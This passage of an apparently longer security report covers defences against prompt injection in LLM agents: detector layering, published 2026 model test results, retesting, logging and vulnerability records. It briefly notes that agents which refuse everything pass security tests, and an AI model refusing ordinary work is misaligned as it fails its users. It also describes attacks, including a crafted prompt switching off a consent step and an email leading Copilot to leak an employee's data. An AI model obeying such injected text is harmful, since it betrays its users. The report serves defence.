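Detection is still useful even if the NCSC's argument is right. David C lists it among the approaches researchers are pursuing, but warns against filters that block known phrases and products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. A fallible detector still reduces the number of attacks that reach the other safeguards, helps a security team identify hostile websites and senders, and forces an attacker to make more attempts. It can also catch attacks that exploit mistakes in the containment, such as the Strands Agents Tools flaw, which let a crafted prompt switch off the step that asked for a person's consent.

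Detection matters most for harm that permissions can't prevent. An injection may change only what an assistant tells its user, for example by making it recommend a fraudulent supplier. The assistant needs no special permission to answer a question, so a company can restrict every tool and still have this problem. In the BrowseSafe-Adapt tests, adapted attacks of this kind worked more often than attacks that required an action, whichever model the agent used.

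Adding a second detector seems an obvious improvement. If each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks, and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1%. In general:

`both miss = (first misses) × (second misses, given that the first has missed)`

The last term is 10% only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated, and they rarely will be when both detectors learned from similar attacks. As an invented example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 attacks contain an explicit command and 100 are subtler. Each detector misses 2% of the explicit attacks and 82% of the subtle ones, and within each group the two detectors' errors are unrelated.

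| | Explicit attacks | Subtle attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One detector misses | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Both detectors miss | 0.4 | 67 | 68 |

Adding the second detector reduces the misses from 100 to 68, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give 10. If an attacker learns to use only subtle injections, the pair misses 67% of them. The second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents and those errors are unrelated, the pair wrongly flags nearly 4%.

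A second layer helps more if it examines something different from the first, such as the agent's actions instead of the document's wording. Before adding one, a developer can run both detectors on the same attacks and count how many of the first detector's misses the second one catches. Separate recall figures for the two detectors don't provide this number.

### What developers report about their newest models

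Developers publish the results of their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results depend so much on the number of attempts that a percentage is hard to use without that number. The table gives some of Anthropic's figures for two 2026 models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for Claude Opus 5 are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded in the probe tests described earlier.

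| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success without extra safeguards (%) | Success with them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0 | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8 | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 32.5 | 10.0 |

The same model resisted every attack in one setting and failed most of the time in another, so a buyer can't judge a model by a single score. The two figures for the graphical interface equal 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests that the test may have covered as few as 14 scenarios and that the safeguards stopped the attack in three of them. The coding results don't show that Opus 5 is easier to attack than the older Opus 4.6, because Anthropic may well have used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios.

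Anthropic's more recent results are better, at least in relative terms. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, although it says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Most of these tests left out the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, so they measure the model more than the service customers buy.

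OpenAI's results are much worse for indirect injection than for direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's October scores as 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. The failure rates are therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, so the model failed nearly 300 times as often against indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The 2.87% failure rate can't be compared with Anthropic's figures unless the attackers and the number of attempts were similar.

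Developers choose their own tests, so outside results are a useful check. The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the GPT-4o detector in an earlier section, has a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, called *FrontierBreach*. It reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so its commercial interest is opposite to the developers', but one reproducible success is enough to show that a model can fail. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

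### Keeping detection working after release

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and detector that was tested, and any of these can change. A new model may follow an injected instruction that the old one ignored. An edit to the system prompt can remove a line that helped the model resist injections. A new tool can make a harmless injection harmful even if the model stays the same, because a hijacked agent can now do more damage. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, it published a separate safety document with new sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Companies that build on such a model need to retest their own applications after an update, since the provider can't test their prompts and tools.

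A developer can replay previously successful attacks after every change to the system, and run a full search for new attacks only after some of them. Each replay can also include a set of harmless tasks to detect whether the agent has begun refusing everything, since such an agent will pass any security test.

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what the model read and did. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output, as well as its use of tools and other services. To rerun the case, an investigator would also need the exact model version, the sampling settings, the origin of each retrieved document, and the detector's score and threshold at the time. These logs contain any private material the model read, so they need protection too. They can also contain the injected instructions, which might hijack a language model that a security team uses to summarise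 the logs.

Logs also have to go back far enough to show where an injection came from. Invicti points out that an injection saved in an agent's long-term memory, or in documents the agent searches, affects every later session that reads it. If a company deletes logs after 30 days but the agent's memory lasts a year, investigators may see the effects but never find the source.

Outsiders discover many of these flaws, so a company needs somewhere for them to report what they find. A useful report includes the date, the application, the attacker's starting position, and the number of attempts made and the number that succeeded. With only a transcript of one successful attack, the company can't tell a common failure from a rare one. The company may also have to pass the report on, because the application's developer controls the permissions and the model's provider controls the training.

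The law covers only part of this problem. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, observes that this duty is not aimed at excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an AI system more power than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third on OWASP's 2026 list.

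Checking a repair to an LLM system takes more runs than checking one to ordinary software. If an attack used to work in 20% of runs, there is an 11% chance that it will fail ten times in a row even though nothing has changed. Showing with 95% confidence that its success rate is now below 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. The tester also has to try different wordings and related techniques, because the repair may block only the original wording. Changes to permissions are much easier to verify. If the agent no longer has a credential for the payments system, a tester can confirm in one attempt that the payments system rejects its request.

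### Vulnerability records for flaws without a patch

Security teams track flaws using CWE entries, which describe types of weakness such as SQL injection, and CVE records, which identify particular flaws in particular products. A CVE record usually lists the affected versions and the fixed version, so a dependency scanner can find systems that still need the update.

This works well when the fix is in code, as it was for the Strands Agents Tools flaw, but less well for a hosted service. Microsoft fixed the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and their scanners had nothing to look for. The CVE record still gave researchers and customers a common name for the flaw and a public description of it.

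Vulnerability records fit worst when the flaw is the model's tendency to obey injected text. No version is free of it, and retraining may only lower the success rate from, say, 5% to 1%, so marking the record as fixed would be misleading. A more useful record would list the model and application versions tested, the success rate before and after the change, the number of attempts, and the permissions that limit the damage. Severity is also hard to express in one number because it depends so heavily on what the agent can reach. Even for the Copilot flaw, Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave clearly different scores. Invicti reports that the 2026 list includes a mapping to a separate OWASP scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

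OWASP (2026) has also expanded the list's mappings to CWE, and the choice of entry can affect how a flaw is repaired. MITRE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, focuses on how the application builds its prompt. David C links instead to CWE-441, the entry for confused deputies, which focuses on whose authority the agent is using. The Copilot flaw fits both descriptions, since an outsider's email contained the instructions and Copilot used the employee's access to get the data.

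Gaps in these records also distort the incident count. CIRCL lists only 29 vulnerabilities under the prompt-injection entry, and OWASP drew its incidents largely from public vulnerability databases. If nobody records a flaw because it has no patch, an attack that uses it is unlikely to appear in the data for the next list.
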